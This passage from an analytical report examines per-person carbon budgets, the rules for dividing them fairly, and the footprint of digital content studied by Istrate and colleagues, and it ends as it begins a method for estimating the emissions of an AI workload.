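| 83 percent | 375 | 688 | 1,126 |

The 1,126 kg figure appears twice because a global budget of 900 billion tonnes gives both a 17 percent chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C and an 83 percent chance of limiting it to 2°C. The same budget per person is therefore very lax for 1.5°C but fairly cautious for 2°C. The study's main results use 501 kg, which gives a 67 percent chance of staying within 1.5°C.

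Estimates of the global budget also differ for the same odds and start date. *Multiscale Orientation Values for Biodiversity, Climate and Water* (Kulionis, Froemelt and Pfister, 2021), a report for the Swiss government, used 395 billion tonnes from 2020 for a 50 percent chance of 1.5°C. It appeared a few months before the IPCC published its estimate of 500 billion tonnes. Over the same 799 billion person-years, 395 billion tonnes would give 494 kg per person per year instead of 626 kg (own arithmetic).

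### Why 626 kg and 634 kg agree

The second and third rows of the first table differ by only 8 kg, but this is a coincidence, so the newer calculation doesn't confirm the older one. The budget in the third row is 3.8 times smaller than in the second, and the number of person-years it is divided by is 3.9 times smaller.

The 626 kg figure is badly out of date. From 2020 to 2025 people emitted about 250 billion tonnes, or 31 tonnes each, which equals 50 years of emissions at 626 kg a year (own arithmetic). The same calculation with the 130 billion tonnes left in 2026 gives about 175 kg per person per year. Today, 626 kg is defensible as a rough annual budget for the years to 2050, but not for the rest of the century.

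The amount per person also depends on the start year. The 130 billion tonnes shrink to about 87 billion by the start of 2027. Divided among 8.2 billion people over the 24 years to 2050, that is about 440 kg per person per year. The Global Carbon Project's 150 billion tonnes, which most likely also count from the start of 2027, give about 760 kg (own arithmetic in both cases). A per-person budget should therefore be given with the odds of staying within 1.5°C, the start year, the end year and the population.

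### Budgets for physicists and their computers

Particle physicists and astronomers have divided the carbon budget this way to judge the emissions from their own work. They depend on accelerators, telescopes, long flights and large computers, so their emissions at work can exceed everything most people emit outside work. They all gave each person an equal share of the budget, but they chose different odds of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

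*Climate impacts of particle physics* (Bloom, Boisvert and colleagues, 2022) uses the IPCC's most cautious budget, 300 billion tonnes for an 83 percent chance of 1.5°C, and arrives at about 1.1 tonnes per person per year until 2050. For comparison, the paper conservatively estimates that digging the main tunnel of the Future Circular Collider, a proposed accelerator near Geneva about 100 km in circumference, would emit 500,000 tonnes, or about 80 tonnes for each of roughly 6,000 physicists.

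This comparison sets a one-off emission against an annual allowance. The 80 tonnes equal more than 70 years of one person's budget. Spread over the 15 years for which physicists plan to run the first collider in the tunnel, they are a little over 5 tonnes a year, or about five annual budgets (own arithmetic). Both results far exceed the limit, but they differ by a factor of 15. Any large investment that people use for years, including the training of an AI model, raises the same choice between counting the emissions all at once and spreading them over the years of use.

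Bloom and colleagues made recommendations on computing but did not calculate its share of the 1.1 tonnes. They want planners to site computing centres where electricity is clean, and they want the centres to tell users how much CO2 a job is likely to cause. They point out that ranking supercomputers by energy efficiency can mislead. A supercomputer in Florida was slightly more efficient than one in California, but fossil fuels supplied 80 percent of Florida's electricity in 2019 and only 36 percent of California's.

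In *Ultra-High-Energy Cosmic Rays*, Coleman, Eser and colleagues (2022) started with 410 billion tonnes from 2022, the budget for a 50 percent chance of staying within 1.5°C. They divided it among 7 billion people and got 60 tonnes each, or about 2 tonnes a year until 2050. That population figure was too low, and using 8 billion would have given 1.8 tonnes a year (own arithmetic). They compared their 2 tonnes with work-related emissions of 18 tonnes per scientist at a German astronomy institute and more than 40 tonnes in Australian astronomy. To reduce emissions from computing, they recommend clean power, better cooling and software written for graphics processors. In one case, rewriting the software made it run more than 150 times faster.

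In *Know your footprint*, Lang, Bhalla and colleagues (2024) start from a carbon budget of 400 billion tonnes, which gives a 67 percent chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Dividing it among 8 billion people over 30 years gives 1.7 tonnes per person per year. They also built an online calculator for physicists to add up their emissions from experiments, their home institute, computing and travel. Membership of one of the two large experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, accounts for 11.9 tonnes of CO2e a year, or seven times the annual budget per person (own arithmetic).

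The table compares the three budgets with the 2026 budgets for the same odds of limiting warming to 1.5°C, assuming 8.2 billion people share the remaining total until 2050. The last column is this report's own calculation, using Forster and colleagues' method.

| | Chance of 1.5°C | Annual budget as published | Same odds from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | 83 percent | 1.1 tonnes | about 0.15 tonnes |
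| Lang and colleagues | 67 percent | 1.7 tonnes | about 0.4 tonnes |
| Coleman and colleagues | 50 percent | about 2 tonnes | about 0.63 tonnes |

Some of these figures were out of date when published and overstated what each person could still emit, which makes the emissions of any activity look smaller by comparison. Lang and colleagues published in 2024 but divided a budget that started in 2020. Subtracting four years of world emissions would have lowered their 1.7 tonnes to about 1.1 tonnes. Bloom and Boisvert (2024), in *Sustainability and Carbon Emissions of Future Accelerators*, repeated a figure of 1.1 tonnes from two years earlier, when the updated amount would have been about half that (both updates are this report's own arithmetic). They compared the 1.1 tonnes with current emissions of 4.7 tonnes per person worldwide and 14.9 tonnes in the United States.

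A longer report from the same field, *Environmental sustainability in basic research* (2025) by the Sustainable HECAP+ Initiative, divides 420 billion tonnes among an average population of 8.8 billion. That is 48 tonnes each, or 1.6 tonnes a year over 30 years (own arithmetic). The footnote that defines this budget gives neither the odds of staying within 1.5°C nor the end year, so readers can't tell how cautious the budget is. The report also gives the collider tunnel's emissions per physicist as 80 times the 1.1-tonne limit, but the original figure was 80 tonnes, which is about 73 times the limit. Both ratios compare the tunnel's total emissions per physicist with a limit for a single year.

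These scientists also had to decide who should be held responsible for an experiment's emissions. Lang and colleagues assign them to the members of the collaboration, because members can reduce the emissions and because there is no clear way to divide knowledge among the public. According to *The carbon footprint of IRAP* (2022), a study of a French astronomy institute, people who want to keep things as they are often argue that the emissions belong to a much larger population, since research serves everyone. Spreading the emissions over a whole country would make each person's share tiny without reducing the total.

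### A constant amount is a convention

An annual budget of 634 kg per person assumes equal emissions every year, which Lang and colleagues call "the most naive assumption". Emissions have to fall to zero, so people could not safely emit 634 kg every year indefinitely, and the world could not have started at that level either. World emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026 amount to 5.3 tonnes per person, so keeping to the constant budget would have required a cut of 88 percent on 1 January.

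Divided equally among 8.2 billion people, the 130 billion tonnes come to 15.9 tonnes each in total. The table compares two ways a person could use up that total: emitting the same amount every year until 2050, or starting at today's average and reducing emissions along a straight line (own arithmetic).

| Year | Constant amount | Straight-line decline |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 634 kg | 4,840 kg |
| 2027 | 634 kg | 3,960 kg |
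| 2028 | 634 kg | 3,080 kg |
| 2029 | 634 kg | 2,200 kg |
| 2030 | 634 kg | 1,320 kg |
| 2031 | 634 kg | 440 kg |
| 2032 to 2050 | 634 kg each year | 0 |
| Total | 15.9 tonnes | 15.9 tonnes |

If emissions fall in a straight line from today's level, they must reach zero in six years to stay within the budget. Total emissions are the area of the triangle under that line, so the time to reach zero is twice the budget divided by current annual emissions (2 × 130 ÷ 43.3). In 2020, with the IPCC's budget of 500 billion tonnes and emissions of about 42 billion tonnes a year, it was nearly 24 years. A straight-line fall from today's level to zero at the end of 2050 would emit 541 billion tonnes, more than four times the current budget.

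The world did not follow the line in 2026. If the decline begins in 2027 with 87 billion tonnes left, emissions have to reach zero by the end of 2030, a year earlier than if the decline had begun in 2026.

The share of the budget that an activity uses also depends on the shape of the path. A service that emits 50 kg a year for each user would use 8 percent of the constant budget every year. On the declining path, the same emissions would use 1 percent of the allowance in 2026 and 11 percent in 2031. From 2032 the allowance is zero, so a share can no longer be calculated, and someone would have to remove 50 kg of CO2 from the air for each user every year to stay within it.

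The constant amount is still the more practical yardstick because it does not depend on a guess about how quickly emissions will fall, and it lets analysts compare services from different years. It is an average over the whole period, not a forecast of what people will emit or a level at which emissions can stay.

### Two tonnes from a different calculation

Some figures that look like carbon budgets come from other calculations. *The carbon footprint of IRAP* gives a world average of 2 tonnes of CO2e per person by 2050 as the level needed for carbon neutrality, and suggests treating it as "an average budget that should not be exceeded". The institute's research emitted 28 tonnes per person working there, 14 times that level.

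*Estimate of the carbon footprint of astronomical research infrastructures* (2022) derives an annual amount per person from the CO2 that land and oceans absorb. Corrected for emissions from land use, this uptake is about 16 billion tonnes a year, or 2 tonnes per person. The study concludes that emissions per person have to fall to that level to reach net zero, and that telescopes and space missions would have to cut their emissions by a factor of at least 20.

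Two tonnes is close to what Coleman and colleagues got from the carbon budget, but this agreement is also accidental. The reasoning behind the target leaves out the sea's delayed warming. If people emitted only as much CO2 as land and oceans absorb, the amount in the air would stop rising, but this warming would continue. At net zero, land and oceans keep absorbing CO2, which offsets the warming. Emitting 2 tonnes per person would cancel that offset and use up a budget of 130 billion tonnes in about eight years (own arithmetic).

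The European Commission's 985 kg per person is also meant as a yearly amount that causes no warming, so it is more like this kind of figure than like a remaining carbon budget. If 8.2 billion people each emitted that much every year, they would use up a budget of 130 billion tonnes in 16 years (own arithmetic).

A pathway target is the amount the average person would emit in a particular year if the world followed a given course of cuts. *Environmental sustainability in basic research* states that the world must at least halve its net emissions before 2030. Its figure for 2016 is 49.4 billion tonnes of CO2e. Half of that is 24.7 billion tonnes, or 2.9 tonnes each for a population of about 8.6 billion in 2030 (own arithmetic). This is more than four times the constant budget of 634 kg, even though both figures come from plans for 1.5°C.

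The difference has several causes. The target applies to one year, and people would have to emit much less in later years. It includes methane and other gases, which a CO2 budget does not. Many pathways also let warming exceed 1.5°C for a time.

An activity can fit within the pathway target and still exceed the constant budget. Barret (2020), in *Estimating, monitoring and minimizing the travel footprint*, calculated that travel for a planned X-ray instrument on a European space telescope caused about 500 tonnes of CO2e a year for some 240 people, or 2.1 tonnes each. That is 72 percent of the pathway target for 2030, but about 330 percent of the constant budget (own arithmetic). A pathway target is useful for checking whether a person or organisation is on course in a given year, but it can't show how much CO2 is left because it doesn't cover emissions in the years before and after.

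Pathway targets have the advantage of using the same unit as most footprints. Kulionis and colleagues offer a rough way to convert the budget to that unit, which is to raise it by about 25 percent to include methane and nitrous oxide. The 634 kg of CO2 would then become about 790 kg of CO2e (own arithmetic). The conversion is crude because methane breaks down within decades while CO2 accumulates, but it gives some idea of how much the mixed units could matter. Nearly all emissions from electricity use are CO2, so raising the budget by the full 25 percent would make an activity's share of it look too small.

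### Who gets how much

All the budgets so far give each person the same share. Kulionis and colleagues describe the step from a planetary limit to a national one as "highly normative", and list responsibility, capability, equality and sovereignty among the principles researchers have applied. They calculated Switzerland's budget under five rules.

In an invented example, a rich and a poor country have 100 million people each and must share 3 billion tonnes of CO2 over 25 years, an average of 600 kg per person per year. Annual emissions are 14 tonnes per person in the rich country and 2 tonnes in the poor one. People in the rich country earn five times as much. Since 1990 the rich country has emitted 500 tonnes per person and the poor country 50. The table shows the annual budget per person under each rule (own arithmetic).

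| Rule | How it divides the total | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | The same for everyone | 600 kg | 600 kg |
| Current emissions | In proportion to what each country emits now | 1,050 kg | 150 kg |
| Need | Half reserved for the poor country's basic construction, the rest shared equally | 300 kg | 900 kg |
| Ability to pay | In inverse proportion to income | 200 kg | 1,000 kg |
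| Past responsibility | Equal shares of all emissions since 1990, past and future | −8,400 kg | 9,600 kg |

The argument for **equal shares** is that nobody owns the atmosphere, so nobody has a better claim to it than anyone else. The rule is easy to apply and hard to manipulate because it needs only population data. *Estimate of the carbon footprint of astronomical research infrastructures* adopts a common target for all people as "a reasonable basis for initiating discussion". Coleman and colleagues also use the rule, but call it "disputable". The rule doesn't account for the fact that people in cold places need more heating, that some countries still lack power grids and hospitals, and that others built theirs by burning coal.

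Economists call sharing **in proportion to current emissions** "grandfathering". Its defenders argue that people have built homes, jobs and power stations around the present level of emissions and can't replace them quickly. The rule also respects the sovereignty of states, which are unlikely to sign an agreement that would shut down their economies. Critics object that it rewards countries for having polluted. In the example, a person in the rich country gets seven times as much as one in the poor country only because they already emit seven times as much.

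Few people defend this rule as fair, but many apply it without naming it. An organisation applies it whenever it sets a target as a percentage cut from its own past emissions. *Environmental sustainability in basic research* cites the Dutch physics institute Nikhef, which plans to halve its air travel by 2030. If every institute did the same, those that fly the most now would still fly the most.

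A rule based on **need** puts emissions for food, warmth and health care before emissions for comfort. A tonne of CO2 from making cement for a clinic does more good than a tonne from a holiday flight, so a country that still has to build clinics should get more. It is hard to decide what counts as a need and how much CO2 it requires. That amount falls as clean technology gets cheaper, since a country that can build solar plants no longer needs a large allowance for coal. The half reserved in the example is arbitrary, and other choices would give very different shares.

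The case for **ability to pay** is that the same expense is a smaller sacrifice for a rich country than for a poor one. A rich country can replace its boilers and power stations sooner, so it can manage with a smaller budget. But the result depends heavily on whether income determines a country's share of the budget or its share of the cuts. If it determines the share of the cuts, the rich country has to make five sixths of all cuts from today's level. That leaves it with about 1,670 kg per person and the poor country with minus 470 kg (own arithmetic). The rule then favours the rich country because the cuts start from each country's current emissions.

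**Past responsibility** follows the principle that those who caused a problem should bear the burden of fixing it. People in rich countries still benefit from roads, factories and wealth that earlier emissions helped create. *Environmental sustainability in basic research* adds that those who will suffer most from climate change have contributed least to it. According to Bloom and colleagues, the United States has emitted more over its history than any other country, and its people now each emit roughly three times the world average.

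The usual objection to counting early emissions is that people who burned coal long ago didn't know about the harm, and most of them are dead. A later start year avoids much of this problem, but countries are then not held responsible for what they emitted before it. If responsibility in the example begins in 2015, with past emissions of 150 tonnes per person in the rich country and 20 in the other, the rich country's budget is minus 2,000 kg instead of minus 8,400 kg (own arithmetic). It is still negative because the remaining budget is small compared with what people have already emitted.

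A negative budget makes sense for a country, which can pay for removals or help others cut emissions. It doesn't work as a yardstick for a single activity, because a service that emits 50 kg can't use up a percentage of a budget of minus 8,400 kg.

National averages also hide large differences between people. *Environmental sustainability in basic research* cites an Oxfam study that found the highest-income tenth of the world's people caused more than half of all emissions from 1990 to 2015. Some of them live in poor countries. A rule that gives a country a larger budget because of need may therefore help its wealthiest residents, unless the government also divides the budget according to need.

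For someone in the rich country, a service that emits 50 kg a year uses 8 percent of their budget under equal shares, 17 percent under the rule based on need, and 25 percent under the rule based on ability to pay, when the budget is divided according to income. For someone in the poor country, the same service uses between 5 and 8 percent under these rules, but 33 percent if shares follow current emissions. Equal shares are therefore more lenient for users in rich countries than the rules based on need or ability to pay, but stricter than a rule based on current emissions.

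## Comparing one activity with a person's whole budget: the study of digital content

Istrate and colleagues also gave everyone an equal share of the carbon budget when they compared it with everyday internet use. Their 2024 study in *Nature Communications* covers web browsing, social media, video and music streaming, and video calls. It leaves out AI, but comparing a chatbot with the budget requires the same steps: describing a typical user, adding up the emissions, choosing a budget, and dividing the emissions by it.

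### An average user's year

The average user in the study spends 3,230 hours a year on digital content, or almost nine hours a day. Most of these hours are based on surveys of internet users aged 16 to 64. The last column of the table was calculated for this report.

| Activity | Hours a year | Gigabytes per hour | Gigabytes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | 730 | 0.105 | 77 |
| Social media | 894 | 0.309 | 276 |
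| Video streaming | 833 | 1.27 or 2.42, depending on resolution | 1,536 |
| Music streaming | 566 | 0.058 | 33 |
| Video calls | 207 | 0.600 | 124 |
| Total | 3,230 | | 2,046 |

Five parts of the internet handle this traffic: data centres, the core network, the access network that connects homes to it, home modems and routers, and users' own devices. Istrate and colleagues studied them using life cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. They left out the manufacture of network equipment, such as undersea cables, because they lacked data and expected its effect to be small.

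The study assigns data centres and the core network a fixed amount of electricity for each gigabyte, and devices, routers and the access network an amount for each hour of use. A smartphone uses 0.0015 kilowatt-hours in an hour and a desktop computer 0.11, about 73 times as much. The study also spreads the emissions from making a device over its hours of use. A phone that lasts three years at five and a half hours a day is used for about 6,000 hours, so each hour accounts for about one six-thousandth of those emissions.

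Multiplying these inputs gives about 222 kilowatt-hours of electricity per user per year: 85 in data centres, 70 in devices, 36 in the core network, 23 in home routers and 9 in the access network (own arithmetic). Emissions from this electricity, plus those from manufacturing and disposal, total 229 kg of CO2e per user per year.

### 4 percent of emissions, 41 percent of the budget

The average person caused between 6.0 and 7.6 tonnes of CO2e in 2019, depending on the estimate, so 229 kg is 3 to 4 percent of that. Istrate and colleagues also put it at 41 percent of an annual budget of 501 kg of CO2, which is each person's equal share if the world is to have a 67 percent chance of staying within 1.5°C.

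The two percentages differ so much because the average person emits 12 to 15 times the budget. Someone who gave up the internet would cut their emissions by less than 4 percent and would still emit more than 11 times the budget (own arithmetic). The lower percentage is the useful one for a person deciding what to cut first, because it shows that most of their emissions come from other things. The higher one shows how much of the budget today's internet use would take up if people had already cut their other emissions to fit within it.

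The published footprint of 229 kg is 46 percent of the 501 kg budget, not the published 41 percent. The study's supplement lists the share as 40.9 percent, which implies a footprint of about 205 kg. Other shares in the study imply similar footprints of 206 kg (55 percent of a 375 kg budget) and 201 kg (7 percent of a 2,878 kg budget).

The most likely explanation is that Istrate and colleagues counted only CO2 in this division because the budget covers only CO2. The other 24 kg, about a tenth of the total, would be methane and other gases, which is a plausible share for electricity that comes partly from coal and gas. Neither the supplement nor the description of the public code in Ecosyste.ms' *internet-environmental-footprint* specifies the gases, so this is an inference. If it is right, the 41 percent is correct and avoids mixing units, but readers cannot reproduce it from the headline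 figure of 229 kg.

### The same footprint against other budgets

The table divides both numerators by several annual per-person budgets (own arithmetic, except for the published 41 percent).

| Annual budget | Odds of 1.5°C and period | Share for 205 kg of CO2 | Share for 229 kg of CO2e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,083 kg | 50 percent, 30 years from 2020 | 10 percent | 11 percent |
| 634 kg | 50 percent, 2026–2050 | 32 percent | 36 percent |
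| 626 kg | 50 percent, 2020–2100 | 33 percent | 37 percent |
| 501 kg | 67 percent, 2020–2100 | 41 percent | 46 percent |
| about 175 kg | 50 percent, 2026–2100 | 117 percent | 131 percent |
| about 109 kg | 67 percent, 2026–2100 | 188 percent | 210 percent |

At even odds, the study's headline result would have been 33 percent. The last row uses the study's own rule with the budget left at the start of 2026. By that rule, digital content alone now takes up almost two people's budgets, although the footprint has not changed. (The rows for 2026 combine a new budget with a footprint based on technology from about 2020, so they are only rough.)

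Across the 15 budgets in the study's supplement, the share ranged from 7 percent, for a 17 percent chance of limiting warming to 2°C, to 55 percent, for an 83 percent chance of limiting it to 1.5°C.

Benqassem and colleagues found almost the same share for Europe, but this doesn't confirm the 41 percent. Their footprint per person and their limit are both about 1.8 times those in the later study, so the ratio is nearly the same (own arithmetic).

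### What makes the footprint larger or smaller

With Norway's electricity, which comes mostly from hydropower, the same user causes 146 kg of CO2e a year and uses 26 percent of the 501 kg budget. With India's electricity, the footprint is 327 kg and the share is 61 percent. The two cases differ only in the carbon intensity of the electricity used near home, which the study puts at 1.54 kg per kilowatt-hour for India and 0.03 for Norway. This electricity comes to about 119 kilowatt-hours a year and covers devices, routers, the access network and half of the core network's use. Multiplying 119 by the difference in carbon intensity gives 180 kg, almost exactly the gap between the two footprints (own arithmetic). Data centres and factories serve the whole world, so their emissions stay the same wherever the user lives.

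Devices cause more than half of the footprint, with 32 percent coming from making and disposing of them and 22 percent from running them. Running data centres causes between 20 and 30 percent. The network equipment maker Ericsson (2025) found that user devices also caused over half of the emissions of the whole information and communication technology (ICT) sector in 2020, split equally between use and the other stages of the devices' lives. Desktop computers use two thirds of the devices' electricity, although people spend only 13 percent of their device hours on them (the 13 percent was calculated for this report). Smartphones take up 53 percent of the hours and use less than 4 percent of the electricity.

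A user's habits affect the footprint about as much as the local power grid does. Someone who does everything on a smartphone, watches video at low resolution and keeps the camera off in calls has a footprint 53 percent smaller for the same number of hours. Someone who watches video at the highest resolution and uses higher quality for music and calls has a footprint about 30 percent larger.

Istrate and colleagues also recalculated the footprint for 2030 under three scenarios for the power sector, keeping everything else about the internet unchanged. In a world heading for 3.5°C of warming, electricity is only 3 percent cleaner and digital content still takes 39 percent of the budget. On a 1.5°C path, the emissions from each unit of electricity fall by 78 percent and the share drops to 12 percent, or about 60 kg. The drop is so large because factories also use the cleaner electricity to make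 chips and circuit boards. Part of the drop depends on bioenergy plants that capture and store their CO2, which hardly exist yet. The Global Carbon Project expects world CO2 emissions to be higher in 2026 than in 2025, so the 12 percent is better read as what clean power could achieve than as a forecast. Even if emissions from digital content fell to 60 kg, they would still take about a third of the 175 kg budget (own arithmetic).

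Digital content uses 55 percent of a person's share of the limit for minerals and metals, mostly because of the gold in circuits. This is the largest percentage in the study, higher than the one for climate, and clean power would not reduce it. The limit is a policy convention set at half of current world use. Doubling the life of devices would cut the 55 percent to 29 percent. It would also cut the carbon footprint by about 16 percent (own arithmetic), because manufacturing emissions would be spread over twice as many hours.

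To test the effect of uncertain inputs, Istrate and colleagues ran the calculation 1,000 times with values drawn at random from a plausible range for each input. In 95 percent of the runs, the share was between 40 and 59 percent. The headline figure of 41 percent is near the bottom of that range and below the average of all runs, 48.7 percent, probably because many of the input ranges extend further above the main estimate than below it. For social media, for example, the main estimate is 0.31 gigabytes an hour and the range is 0.09 to 0.84. Every run used the same budget of 501 kg, so the range of 40 to 59 percent does not include the much greater uncertainty about the budget.

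### Energy by the gigabyte

The study divides the 196 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity that data centres worldwide used in 2020 by the 4.74 trillion gigabytes they sent out, which gives 0.041 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte. This treats all their work as if its purpose were to send data. A bank's databases and a laboratory's simulations use a lot of electricity but send out little data, so the calculation assigns part of their emissions to streaming. Video makes up three quarters of the average user's data, so the study assigns it three quarters of the user's data-centre electricity, although sending a stored film takes little computation.

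For AI, the method would instead underestimate energy use, because a chatbot's answer requires heavy computation but is only a few kilobytes long. At 0.041 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte, a 10-kilobyte reply would use about 0.0000004 kilowatt-hours, roughly 1/700 of the lower of the two estimates that Gilbert quotes for a ChatGPT query (own arithmetic).

The inputs also give an implausible total when applied to all internet users. If about 5 billion users each needed 85 kilowatt-hours in data centres, the total would be 424 billion kilowatt-hours, more than twice what all data centres used for all purposes in 2020 (own arithmetic). The study's average user must therefore watch more, or in higher quality, than real users do on average. Correcting only this would reduce the 229 kg by at least a tenth. The overall footprint also looks high. Multiplied by 5 billion users, it comes to 1.15 billion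 tonnes, while Ericsson estimates 764 million tonnes for the entire ICT sector in 2020, including businesses. However, Ericsson belongs to the industry it measures, and Istrate and colleagues quote a range of 1.0 to 1.7 billion tonnes from other research, so the comparison does not show which figure is wrong.

The excess may partly come from how the study counted hours of use. Istrate and colleagues note that data on users' habits are scarce, and they relied mainly on market surveys and statistics websites. The split between devices for web browsing comes from a survey in the United Kingdom. The study takes four hours of video calls a week as typical, based on a survey by the conferencing company Dialpad in which 46 percent of respondents spent less than that. It also counts the hours for each activity separately, although people often play music while they browse. Its total of almost nine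 hours a day exceeds the average user's seven hours online.

Other choices reduce the footprint. It excludes video games, connected household gadgets and the energy for producing and uploading videos.

The data on habits date from 2019 to 2022, before chatbots were widely used, and some of the technical data are older. For example, the figure for desktop computers' electricity use is a projection from 2012. Istrate and colleagues assumed that the core network's efficiency improved by 2 percent a year after 2014, while earlier studies used 12.5 or 20 percent. At 12.5 percent, the network would have needed half as much electricity per gigabyte by 2020 as at 2 percent (own arithmetic). Later papers, including *Environmental footprint quantification and optimization methods for digital poster design*, still quote the 229 kg as a current figure.

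Finally, the figure of 41 percent is right for the average internet user, but the per-person budget is calculated for everyone alive, including infants and people without a connection. Which?'s *The online world has a real-life environmental impact* puts the number of users in 2024 at 5.35 billion, or 66 percent of the population. If everyone else has no digital footprint, digital content uses 27 percent of the world's combined budget (own arithmetic), which is the figure needed to judge the internet as a whole.

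### Room for food, heating and travel

The same 501 kg budget also has to cover food, heating and travel. Food and transport each cause about a fifth of an average person's emissions. At 1.2 to 1.5 tonnes of CO2e, each equals roughly 240 to 300 percent of the budget (own arithmetic). Istrate and colleagues call shares above 40 percent very high because they leave so little for everything else, but they don't derive this threshold. Whether 41 percent is too much depends on how much of a person's budget digital content ought to get, which the study doesn't specify.

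A full absolute sustainability assessment includes this step. It is a life cycle assessment whose result analysts compare with the activity's own share of a global environmental limit. The usual measure, which de Bantel, Pirson and colleagues (2026), in *UNCASExt*, present as a formula, is:

**absolute sustainability ratio = emissions of the activity ÷ (share assigned to the activity × global budget)**

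If the ratio is 1 or less, the activity stays within its share of that limit. It counts as sustainable only if it does so for every environmental limit assessed, not just climate.

Analysts can set an activity's share of the carbon budget according to its share of household spending. If households spend 5 percent of their money on devices and internet services, digital content gets 5 percent of the budget. Spending is a rough sign of what people value, and national statistics offices already collect the data. But social media and most web pages are free to use, so this method gives them too little. It also gives an activity a larger share whenever its price goes up.

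Dividing the budget in proportion to current emissions, or grandfathering, gives no information about the activity being studied. An activity that causes 4 percent of a person's emissions gets 4 percent of the budget, so the ratio of its emissions to its share always equals the person's total emissions divided by the total budget. With average emissions of 5.3 tonnes of CO2 and a budget of 501 kg, the ratio is 10.6 for streaming, beef or flights.

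A rule based on need first sets aside enough of the carbon budget for essentials, then divides what is left. But internet use is itself partly a need, since many people use it to work, study and bank, and there are no data on how much of that use is necessary.

The table applies these rules to 205 kg of CO2 and a budget of 501 kg. The 5 percent for spending and the amounts for need are invented. The last row adds a rule based on the share of waking hours people spend online, which is over 40 percent. All calculations are this report's own.

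| Rule | Slice for digital content | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Current emissions (3.9 percent of the total) | 19 kg | 10.6 |
| Spending (5 percent) | 25 kg | 8.2 |
| Need (300 kg set aside, a quarter of the rest) | 50 kg | 4.1 |
| Waking hours (40 percent) | 200 kg | 1.0 |

Digital content is almost sustainable under the last rule, but under the first its emissions have to fall by more than 90 percent. The rule based on time is hard to defend, because a heated home and a full refrigerator are useful whether or not anyone is paying attention to them, but it shows that an hour online causes fewer emissions than an average waking hour. De Bantel and colleagues report that, in earlier research, the choice of rule affected the results more than any other source of uncertainty examined.

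Even with an agreed rule, an activity's share of the budget has to cover the same things as its emissions. De Bantel and colleagues list many published assessments in which it doesn't. A common error is to count emissions along the whole supply chain but base the share on gross value added, which covers only the value an industry creates itself. The assessment then counts the emissions of chip factories and power stations against a data-centre company without giving it any of their budget. Another error is to count everything an industry produces but base its share only on sales to final consumers, which leaves out sales to other businesses.

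They calculated the effect of such mismatches for every combination of industry and region in EXIOBASE, a database of trade between industries. At the median, the slice was 4.6 times too small, so an activity with a published ratio of 4.6 might be just within its limit. When analysts count whole supply chains, the slices of different industries can add up to more than 100 percent of the budget, because the same power station's emissions are counted for the electricity company, the data centre and the streaming service. De Bantel and colleagues consider this legitimate as long as the emissions overlap in the same way.

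The 2025 guidance on these assessments from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre doesn't prescribe one rule for everybody. De Bantel and colleagues recommend calculating the result with every applicable rule, or giving reasons for using only some.

### Pathways for the whole industry

The ICT industry has an agreed target, which avoids the question of what share of a person's budget each activity should get. ITU's *Greenhouse gas emissions trajectories for the information and communication technology sector*, a standard from the United Nations telecommunications agency published in January 2020, requires the sector to cut its emissions by 45 percent between 2020 and 2030. The agency wrote it with two industry associations, GSMA and GeSI, and with the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which checks companies' climate targets. According to ITU's *ICT industry to reduce greenhouse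 gas emissions by 45 per cent* (2020), these were the first ICT-specific targets that SBTi approved.

ITU, GeSI, GSMA and SBTi's *Guidance for ICT Companies Setting Science Based Targets* translates the pathway into cuts in emissions from companies' own operations: 53 percent for data centres, 45 percent for mobile networks and 62 percent for fixed networks. To find its target, a company multiplies its base-year emissions by a factor from a table. For example, a mobile network that emitted 250,000 tonnes in 2019 had to cut its emissions to 79.4 percent of that, or 198,500 tonnes, by 2025.

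The working group compared three ways of setting the pathway. The first halved emissions between 2015 and 2030, as in an IPCC scenario. The second used SBTi's general cut of 42 percent in ten years. The third started from a carbon budget and let the sector keep its existing share of the world's electricity. All three take the sector's present size as given, so the pathway is a form of grandfathering. Companies also start from their own past emissions, and the guidance recommends the most recent year with data as the base year. A data-centre operator that doubled its emissions before setting a target may therefore emit twice as much in 2030 as one that did not.

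If the footprint of digital content fell by 45 percent in line with the pathway, it would drop from 205 kg of CO2 to 113 kg in 2030. That is 23 percent of the 501 kg budget, but 64 percent of the 175 kg available per year if the 2026 budget has to last until 2100 (own arithmetic). A company can therefore meet its target in full while its content takes up a growing share of its users' remaining budget.

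The pathway also has no quantified goals after 2030, and ITU still lists the 2020 edition as in force. ITU's work programme lists a revision as under study and scheduled for December 2026, which would add goals for years such as 2035. Its supporters are the telecoms companies Orange, Huawei and Ericsson and the Chinese research academy CAICT, so companies that the standard covers are again helping to write it. Meanwhile, SBTi has replaced its general rules for companies with the *Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0* (2026). The revision took two years, according to NewClimate Institute's *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0*.

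It is difficult to check whether the industry is on course. Ericsson found that the industry's emissions were about 5 percent higher in 2020 than in 2015. IT-Online reported on an assessment of 200 digital companies. Of these, 151 had submitted near-term targets for their operations, but only 114 targets had outside validation. The 163 companies that disclosed their electricity use consumed 494 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024, about 1.7 percent of the world's total, and ten of them accounted for more than half of the group's consumption. A worldwide database of the sector's energy use and emissions is still in preparation. ITU (2026) describes a 2025 pilot with 13 companies to test whether companies could supply the data.

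## How the emissions of an AI workload are measured

Few AI companies publish data on the energy their models use, so researchers usually have to calculate the emissions of an AI workload themselves. A workload can be a single reply, a year of one person's use or the training of a whole model. The calculation is the same in each case:

**emissions = chip energy × data-centre overhead × carbon intensity + share of embodied emissions**

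Chip energy is the power the chips draw multiplied by the time they run. Overhead is expressed as power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the data centre's total electricity use divided by the part that reaches the computers. A PUE of 1.10 means that cooling and power conversion add 10 percent to the computers' electricity use. Some studies count only the AI chips and leave out ordinary processors, memory and networking, according to *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (Kim, Yoo and Chung, 2025), a review of measurement methods.

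The table shows the calculation for one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, used for a year. Most of the inputs come from *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper from the carbon-accounting company Watershed. The calculations are this report's own and assume that the chip draws an average of half its 700-watt maximum.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chip energy | 0.35 kilowatts × 8,760 hours | 3,066 kWh |
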